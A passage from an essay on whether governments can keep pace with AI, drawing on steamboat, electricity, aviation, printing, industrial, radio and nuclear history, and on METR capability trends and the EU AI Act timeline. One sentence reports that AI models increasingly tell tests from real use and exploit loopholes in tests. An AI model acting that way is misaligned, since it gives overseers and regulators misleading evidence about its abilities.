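The rate halved after the 1838 Act and fell by nearly three-quarters after the 1852 Act. To separate the laws' effects from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. In this model, the 1838 Act made no statistically significant difference. After the 1852 Act, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict, and the death rate about 83 per cent lower.

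When the supposed starting date of the second law was moved back to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was responsible. The formal test for a change in the pattern after 1852 has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the result still passes when this is corrected.

They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projected rate in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling. The law seems to have saved many lives partly by bringing forward improvements that would have come anyway.

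Many of those improvements were mechanical. Boilers usually burst at or near a dock, where the crew kept the fire burning to save time. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The "doctor pump", which kept working while the boat stood still, spread in the years just before 1852, so it may explain some of the drop after that date.

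Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. This is plausible, but their model contains no measure of research. Only 500 separate copies of the Franklin Institute's report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, 10,000 copies of a government report with long extracts from it were printed, yet the model shows no significant extra fall in explosions from 1850. Knowledge may have spread too gradually for the model to detect its effect, and some of it reached the boats through the tests required by the 1852 Act.

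*Not Originally Intended*, the Claremont Review of Books' sceptical review of a later book by Mashaw, argues that safety agencies mostly take credit for technological progress. It points out that American highway deaths per passenger-mile fell about as fast in the three decades before the country had a highway safety agency as afterwards. The steamboat figures support this argument for 1838 but not for 1852, when explosions fell well below the trend.

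The stronger law still had gaps. It covered only passenger steamers, and the nine supervisors had no common superior. In 1865 the Sultana, which could legally carry 376 people, took on more than 2,400 despite a badly repaired boiler. The steamer exploded near Memphis, killing about 1,700. Congress put the inspectors under a central office in 1871, but in 1904 the General Slocum passed an inspection a month before it caught fire in New York. Its firefighting equipment was defective, and more than 1,000 people died.

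### Electricity and aviation

New York also struggled to enforce its rules on electricity. A state law of 1884 ordered the city's overhead wires underground, but companies resisted and the work went slowly. On 11 October 1889 a live wire killed John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, in front of a crowd in lower Manhattan (h2g2, *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks*, 2023). Three days later the mayor complained that burial was too slow to keep people safe, and that night more than a thousand electric lights were dark (History News Network). Over the following months the city cut down many of the wires, and burial went ahead.

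In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article of November 1889, the inventor Thomas Edison argued that burying high-voltage wires would merely move the deaths to manholes, houses and shops. He instead proposed a limit of 600 or 700 volts on direct current, which flows one way, and wanted to ban alternating current, which repeatedly reverses. These rules would have outlawed his main rivals' systems but not his own company's underground network in New York, which used direct current at no more than 220 volts.

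Edison denied that he was seeking a monopoly and said he had stopped his own company from selling an alternating-current system whose patents it owned. The danger was also real, but the campaign against alternating current went well beyond neutral safety advice. In December 1888 the engineer Harold Brown publicised a demonstration in which alternating current killed large animals in front of a committee that was choosing a method of execution. He stressed that the committee had recommended the same voltage companies used for lighting.

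Within days of Feeks's death, the president of New York's Board of Health had come to agree with Edison that the city should limit the strength of the current, the New York Sun reported in *Edison Predicted It*. Alternating current nevertheless became the standard for public supply, and engineers made it acceptably safe with better insulation, grounding and protective devices. Banning it would have solved the safety problem but sacrificed the more useful technology. Fire insurers had a more neutral interest because they paid for the damage. New York's underwriters issued wiring rules in 1881, and a national code followed in 1897.

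Aviation companies in the United States asked for regulation because fear of flying hurt their business, and industry leaders thought the public would not trust aeroplanes without federal standards. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, but the country had no general federal safety law for civil flying until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. Stunt flyers had frequent accidents in the meantime. The Act let the Department of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Flying eventually became one of the safest ways to travel, though this took decades and owed much to better aircraft.

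### Rules before a disaster

Biologists and the US government made rules for recombinant DNA before it had caused any known harm. Researchers first made these molecules, which combine genetic material from different sources, in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

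The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

Because the later evidence was reassuring, it is hard to say whether the rules prevented anything. Asilomar still shows that people can restrain a promising technology on suspicion alone and loosen the restraints when they learn more. It helped that the field was small and depended heavily on public money, and that hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. Microbiologists also had long experience of containing dangerous organisms. The organisers kept the agenda narrow and set aside biological weapons, on which agreement would have been much harder.

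### Why estimates of regulatory lag mislead

Writers who ask whether governments can keep up with AI sometimes list how many years earlier technologies went without regulation. Each figure depends on the writer's choice of which event to count from and which law to count to.

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | First major explosion, 1816 | Alabama's safety law, 1826 | 10 years |
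| Steamboats | First major explosion, 1816 | Second federal law, 1852 | 36 years |
| Aviation | First powered flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years 5 months |
| Aviation | Congress opens airmail to private carriers, February 1925 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 1 year 3 months |
| Electricity | Feeks's death, October 1889 | New York's law on burying wires, 1884 | minus 5 years |

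Both aviation figures are defensible, although Congress's delay is about eighteen times as long when counted from 1903 as when counted from 1925. Starting in 1903 makes sense if a government should prepare as soon as an invention works. But the Wright brothers' aeroplane carried no paying passengers and threatened few people besides its pilot. Starting in 1925, when private companies gained access to a steady income from airmail, is reasonable if safety law became urgent when flying became a regular business.

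Choosing which law marks the end of the delay is just as difficult. Alabama's steamboat law did little, since most boats crossed state lines, and the federal law of 1838 had no measurable effect. If we measure the delay up to a law's passage without checking whether the law worked, we can mistake a failure for a success. Ogburn's half-century lag for workmen's compensation had a similar weakness, because he chose its starting date by his own judgement.

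Lists of the lags between new technologies and the laws regulating them also tend to leave out technologies that never got a comparable law, which makes governments look more responsive than they were. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, says historians of British government have made the same mistake by studying successful reforms more than failures. Bartrip counts the British response to boiler explosions among these neglected failures, even though the explosions killed many people and led to official inquiries and frequent demands for action.

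A single figure can also combine different kinds of delay. The first major steamboat explosion came 36 years before the second federal law. The Franklin Institute published sound evidence on the causes about 20 years after the explosion, and Congress took another 16 years to pass an adequate law. Some knowledge was available even before the Institute published its evidence, since France had boiler regulations from 1823 and the Institute's journal printed translations in the early 1830s. Faster research could have shortened the wait for evidence but would have done little to shorten Congress's delay.

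### What made control possible, and how AI compares

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that compares steamboat regulation with a vetoed California AI bill, argues that rules succeed only if they combine technical expertise, central oversight and the ability to adapt. That is too strong, because steamboat explosions fell sharply after 1852, although the inspectors had no central head until 1871. The cases suggest somewhat different conditions for success: visible and repeated harm, an operator the state can identify, experts inside the government, and failures small enough to survive.

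Boiler explosions were public and kept happening. Each one gave reformers another chance to pass a law, which they needed because the bills that followed the explosions of 1824 and 1830 both failed. Some of the harm from AI is also visible, such as fraud with cloned voices, but other harm is much harder to notice. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system may never learn why, or that thousands of others had the same experience. For the most serious dangers, such as losing control of an advanced system, experts disagree about whether smaller failures would give a clear warning first.

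A steamboat had an owner, a captain and an engineer, and it had to dock, so an inspector could find it and keep it there. The largest AI systems are similar, because a fairly small number of companies develop them in large data centres. Models that anyone can download, alter and run privately are much harder to find and stop, and small models trained for a single dangerous purpose may be harder still to find. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that Nathan Calvin, an adviser on the California bill, considered these small models essentially beyond the reach of any regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom cited the possible danger of smaller models as one reason for his veto. How far regulators can find and stop dangerous AI therefore depends on whether the main danger comes from the leading companies or from widely available models.

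The state also needs people who can tell a sound rule from a useless or self-serving one. In 1852 there was no established engineering profession, so the government chose inspectors with experience in the steamboat trade and barred them from cases in which they had an interest. Their judgement was sometimes contested. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) studies working engineers' resistance to the Evans safety guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the new law.

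Governments can hire AI specialists or pay for independent research, as the Treasury did in the 1830s. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff, and they need those companies' cooperation to examine unreleased systems. Even specialists can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, much as early engineers couldn't explain why boilers burst. The condition is achievable for AI, but people disagree about whether governments can build enough expertise quickly enough to judge the most advanced systems.

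Whether AI failures will be small enough to survive is the most seriously disputed of the four. The Sultana explosion was a terrible disaster, but the country survived it and Congress could write a better law. The same was true of the mistakes in the 1838 Act, which led to deaths for 14 years. Most AI failures so far have been survivable too. Ord thinks a future one might not be, while Pinker doubts that anyone can usefully quantify such a danger. If Ord is right, governments can't rely on correcting a weak law after a disaster. They would have to act beforehand, as the biologists did in 1975, but they would be dealing with companies that already have customers, investors and rivals.

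## Did earlier technological revolutions lead to better political institutions?

Printing, industrial machinery, radio and nuclear weapons changed who held power or what rulers had to fear. Better government sometimes followed, though often generations later, and radio helped the Nazis as they dismantled German democracy. These changes had wider political effects than safety laws, which make a technology less dangerous but leave the government that passes them much as it was.

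### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg invented Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, and 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, as the economist Jared Rubin notes in *Printing and Protestants* (2012), and used presses for indulgences and crusade propaganda. Its critics could use them too. Martin Luther began his attack on Church doctrine and abuses in 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers also wrote short pamphlets that people could hide easily and read aloud to those who couldn't read. Printers in other towns usually reprinted such works instead of importing them, so they were cheaper for people who lived near a press.

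Historians have long disagreed about whether the Reformation depended on printing. Large, literate and independent cities may have been more likely both to acquire a press and to turn Protestant, even if neither caused the other. In Rubin's raw figures, cities with a press were if anything less likely to become Protestant. After he controlled for population and political independence, the estimated effect of a press was positive but not statistically significant.

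Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread out from there in rough circles, so distance helps to predict which cities had a press, and he argues that distance did not directly affect a city's religion. He also controlled for distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, where the main reformers worked. He estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The estimated effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), gives 29 points as the minimum for 1600.

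These estimated effects are very large, and they are valid only if distance from Mainz mattered solely through printing. Most of the religious variation in the data also comes from the Holy Roman Empire, which covered roughly Germany and its neighbours. In *The reformation and the book*, Pettegree and Hall doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere in Europe.

Rubin measured the religion of cities, which is weak evidence of how well they were governed. Towns that accepted the Reformation generally ended clerical privileges and confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth. Power moved from bishops to city councils and princes, many of whom were no more tolerant. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. France then fought religious civil wars, and the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people in central Europe.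 Dynastic rivalry and the religious division that printing had helped spread both contributed to these wars.

Printing eventually helped representative government. During the English conflicts of the 1640s, pamphleteers argued in public about who should rule, and one London bookseller collected about 22,000 pamphlets and newsbooks in twenty years. Parliament let the law that required a licence to print lapse in 1695, and in the 1770s, more than three centuries after Gutenberg, newspapers won the practical freedom to report its debates. Voters could then learn what their representatives had said and hold them to account more easily. Cheap books were not enough on their own, since Chinese printers had been at work for centuries before Gutenberg was born and no parliament had resulted.

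### Industrialisation and the vote

Britain's industrial revolution raised output long before it did much for most workers' wages. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time it ended.

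| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen's explanation is mainly economic. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Factory owners saved and invested much of their profit, and by about mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow in line with output. Other historians put more weight on war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which imposed tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846. If they are right, politics contributed more to the pause in wage growth, because landowners dominated the Parliament that kept the tariffs.

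Newer data make the pause in wage growth look milder. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts finds that output per worker grew by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, while wages adjusted for the prices workers paid grew by 12 per cent. Wages adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced grew faster, and this is the right measure for calculating how national income was divided. On that measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. Profits also took a larger share, mostly at the expense of landlords. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?* (2019), also argue that earlier estimates understate workers' incomes during the industrial revolution.

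Crafts's figures weaken the claim that capitalists took the gains at the workers' expense, but they don't show that workers did well. A 12 per cent rise in wages over fifty years is tiny, although Crafts points out that the population growth of those years would once have pushed wages down. Wage figures also leave out child labour in mills and the danger of factory work.

Parliament was slow to deal with child labour. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Early laws on child workers had almost no enforcement. In 1832 Parliament adopted new election rules, and the Parliament elected under them passed the Factory Act of 1833. The Act banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and created a national inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten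 hours a day.

Before the Great Reform Act of 1832, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament of their own. The Act gave seats to those cities and raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. It came after the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether fear of such unrest persuaded existing voters to support reform.

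Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Nearly all the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. The average share of a constituency's seats held by pro-reform politicians rose from 43 to 57 per cent. After allowing for earlier voting and local conditions, they found that nearby riots explained about half of the rise. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain all of it. One method used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, because unrest spread from there along the roads. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

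This is good evidence that unrest changed votes, but an election was only one of the obstacles to reform. In a follow-up, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck study the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which reform survived by 302 votes to 301. They found that the rural riots had no detectable effect on how MPs voted. Violence in the cities had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Some MPs also supported the bill because they expected to gain from it. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have decided the vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said his own motive was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

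New technology had helped to cause the rural riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more rioting where farmers had adopted threshing machines, and less where displaced labourers could find other work. So machines helped to widen the vote, partly through the anger of the people they had harmed. Other hardships can have the same political effect. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* summarises related research in which riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. (Why rulers might answer unrest with votes instead of temporary concessions is a matter for a later section.)

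The rioters gained very little. The 1832 Act did not give farm labourers the vote, and most did not get it until 1884. Aidt and Franck list the factory reform of 1833 and the Poor Law of 1834 among measures that favoured the existing elite, and the Poor Law deliberately made public relief harsh. All men over 21 could vote from 1918, but women could not vote on the same terms until 1928. British government became much better at one of the five tasks of a wise institution, weighing the interests affected by its decisions, but this took about a century.

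### Radio in Germany

Germany's experience with radio shows how quickly a technology that served a democratic government can serve its opponents instead. German stations avoided politics for most of the 1920s. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, began broadcasting political news that favoured its own position and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Adolf Hitler took control of radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

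Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this reversal to measure how broadcasts affected votes. They calculated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared changes in the Nazi vote in places with good and poor reception. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. In March 1933 radio helped the party, which they estimate would have won 41.0 per cent without it instead of 43.9 per cent.

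If the Nazi vote had been 2.9 points lower in 1933 and Hitler's nationalist coalition partners had still won their 8 per cent, the coalition would have fallen from about 52 per cent to 49, just short of a majority. That probably would not have saved German democracy. Hitler was already chancellor, his police were arresting Communists, and the law that let him rule by decree needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies in any case. Radio also did not create the Nazi movement. The party's vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to over 18 per cent in 1930, during an economic collapse and without access to the airwaves.

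After the Nazis had consolidated power, their broadcasts led more ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by records of massacres during the Black Death. In places with a Jewish community but little history of anti-Semitism, the propaganda reduced denunciations, though the regime could still use force there.

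Weimar ministers used their influence over radio programmes to protect democracy, and this worked while they were in office. But they created no safeguard that would stop the next chancellor from using radio against democracy.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments made their boldest attempt to redesign institutions around nuclear weapons almost immediately, and it failed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Inspectors would enforce the rules, no country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. Each government would have had to trust its rival to keep a promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which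 a deal that would benefit all sides fails because nobody can make one of them keep its promise. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

More limited agreements came after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and decode. The following year, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". It reduced the danger that slow communication would start a war neither government wanted, though it did nothing to settle their dispute.

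The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did more. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty helped, but it is hard to say how much, because many countries also gave up on the bomb under American or Soviet pressure or because they had an ally's protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and the five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons.

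These institutions are only part of the reason there has been no nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine whose crew could not contact Moscow. By several accounts, the captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People disagree about how close either incident came to war, since others might have stopped it later, but it was by chance that those particular men were on duty.

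### Was Marx wrong about institutions?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib draw a much more hopeful lesson from industrialisation. In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, they compare Karl Marx with writers who fear that AI will permanently concentrate power. They argue that Marx saw real pressures in early industrial society: falling wages, the accumulation of capital and the concentration of power. He predicted a crisis and called for a complete break with capitalism, but they think he didn't foresee how markets and governments would respond. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is spread more widely.

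Goldstein and Salib argue that early fortunes in oil and steel did not lead to permanent control because owners of a scarce resource could not stop other people from inventing substitutes. They also point to the American government's breakup of Standard Oil and to the welfare state, which grew out of voters' demands for public services and redistribution. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted these responses in detail, and they think forecasts of disaster from AI may also fail to foresee how people will respond. In an interview with Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, they treat the continued success of free markets and democracy as their "null hypothesis", the view to hold until someone gives good reason to drop it.

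This is broadly right about British wages after 1840, but democracy had little to do with the start of the recovery. Real wages began to rise when at most 6 per cent of the population could vote, decades before Britain had a welfare state. In Allen's model, investment ends the pause in wage growth, and voters play no part. This supports Goldstein and Salib's claims about markets more than their claims about democracy.

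The history of social insurance doesn't fit their account neatly either. Germany began compensating injured workers a generation before the United States, which was far more democratic. Germany was then a monarchy, and its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to draw workers away from socialism. Marx may even have helped make his own forecast wrong, because governments that feared a socialist revolution had a reason to make concessions.

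The United States is also the strongest evidence against the idea that liberal institutions reliably cope with the pressures of new technology. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made it much quicker to separate cotton from its seeds, and British mills bought the crop. The number of enslaved Americans rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. The country had competitive elections and secure property rights for white men, and it used both to protect slavery. Abolition took a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

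Goldstein and Salib could fairly reply that a country which enslaves people isn't liberal, and that Russia, where a revolution in Marx's name succeeded in 1917, had hardly any liberal institutions. Weimar Germany is harder to dismiss, because it had a market economy, votes for women and social insurance. One could say that its democracy was too young and weak to count, as Adena and colleagues suggest by calling it "unconsolidated". But if we treat every collapse as proof that the institutions were never properly liberal, no evidence could count against the theory.

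Goldstein and Salib's comparison between liberalism and its rivals is much stronger. The Soviet Union and China both attempted the kind of break Marx had called for, and both suffered famines that killed millions. A country choosing between liberal reform and revolution would have good reason to choose reform. Still, the best available institutions may not be good enough for a particular danger. Goldstein and Salib deny that they are arguing for complacency and accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating to cope with AI.

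### Judging from the survivors

Britain is a popular example of adaptation because it adapted successfully, but judging a risk only from cases that ended well is survivorship bias. Of the large industrial powers in 1938, Britain, France and the United States were democracies, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were dictatorships, and Japan's government was dominated by its armed forces. An observer that year could reasonably have concluded that industrial society led to tyranny more often than to democracy. Liberal government later succeeded in Germany, Italy and Japan, after a war that killed more than 60 million people.

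Historians can correct for survivorship bias among countries by studying the ones that failed, but we have only one world in which to study nuclear weapons. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the missile crisis at between one in three and even. Suppose that someone in 1962 thought two accounts equally likely: either careful leadership had kept the risk of war down to 1 per cent, or the risk was one in three. Peace would follow 99 per cent of the time on the first account and 67 per cent of the time on the second. The peaceful outcome should therefore have raised their confidence in the first account only from 50 per cent to about 60.

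## Can institutions keep pace with AI?

British government took about a century to adjust to industrial machinery, and American states took about half a century to compensate the workers it injured. Delays like these do more damage if the technology changes greatly within a few years. Whether institutions can keep pace with AI depends partly on how fast AI is changing and partly on how soon those changes affect people outside the laboratory.

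### Acting too early or too late

The pacing problem, regulation's tendency to lag behind technology, arises partly because making a law takes many steps. A legislature has to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and often create a body to enforce it, while a software company can release a new version in an afternoon. The delay matters less where existing law is broad enough to cover the new product, as fraud law covers scams that use a cloned voice.

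Faster lawmaking would not solve the whole problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, buildings and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

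One of Collingridge's examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Congestion and exhaust fumes became serious only after millions of people had come to depend on driving. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong.

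The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unlike cars, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Regulators may therefore have misleading evidence as well as too little.

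### A century in a decade

The pacing problem would become much worse if AI took over a large share of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this would probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid technical progress driven by AI speeding up AI research.

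Their argument is about the supply of research labour. Global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Each year, developers have been using about 4.5 times as much computing power to train leading models. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, and improvements made after the initial training contribute roughly another factor of three. Together, these changes improve the best models as much as if training computation grew more than thirtyfold every year.

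This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the research, but a long period of modest change could end abruptly. To use invented numbers, suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second and to about 1,112 in the third.

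Ten times as much effort would not produce ten times as many discoveries, because experiments take time and researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. Particle physicists would still have to build expensive machines, and drug developers would still have to wait to see how patients responded.

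"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade to show what tenfold acceleration would mean for governments. In this scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

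In the real crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on Cuba. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade, six days after learning about the missiles. At ten times the speed, he would have had about 14 hours to decide. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

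If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think and talk at their current speed, so they would have a tenth as much time to respond to each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century of inventions at the usual pace, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Official timetables may not speed up either. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay was partly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

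They don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall, and they think AI advisers could help governments decide. The comparison with people who are hardly ever awake somewhat exaggerates the burden, because most inventions, such as the transistor, need no new political decision. The burden would depend on how many inventions did need one, as nuclear weapons did, and we can't infer that from a faster rate of research alone.

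### How far AI advances while a law is passing

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to get from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. If an AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows over that period by a factor of

$$2^{40/d}$$

One widely used measure of capability comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly by paying people to attempt them. They then calculate the task length at which an AI system would succeed half the time, which they call the system's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, and the AI may finish it much faster than a person would.

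The doubling time depends on which years are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table applies these figures to the 40 months of the AI Act and to the nine months that California took to pass a narrower law in 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 40 months |
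|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend for 2019–2025) | 2.4-fold | about 50-fold |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 4.3-fold | about 630-fold |
| 4 months (a round figure for comparison) | 4.8-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 8.4-fold | about 13,000-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different amounts of growth over 40 months. METR's uncertainty range for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 days, which would mean 2,700-fold growth, to 161 days, which would mean 190-fold growth. Growth over the shorter timetable depends much less on the doubling time, which is a good practical reason for passing narrow laws quickly and revising them.

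The trend continued after January. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the findings as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgement.

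A system that can do one-hour tasks today would, after 50-fold growth, do tasks that take a person more than a week of full-time work, and after 1,000-fold growth, tasks that take about half a working year. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for version 1.1, and both projections are well above that limit. Only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more had been timed with human participants.

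The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite standards of success. The skilled people whom METR times know no more about the project than a new employee would. A horizon based on a 50 per cent success rate is a poor guide to work in which failing half the time would be unacceptable. METR (2026) adds that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require collaboration.

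A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the horizon's doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is therefore better for rapid growth than for any particular horizon.

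A government needs to respond when AI starts doing a different kind of thing, such as making purchases by itself after previously only giving advice. It doesn't need a new law every time the horizon doubles, just as it doesn't need a new traffic law for every increase in engine power. The doubling calculation shows how much the horizon could grow during the legislative process, but not how many times AI would start doing a different kind of thing.

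### What governments have done since 2021

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices and put strict conditions on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament and member states spent much of 2023 negotiating rules for the models behind such products.

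| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce those duties |
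| December 2027 | New date for many of the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026 |

The last date in the table is the result of a delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Many of the rules for high-risk uses will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

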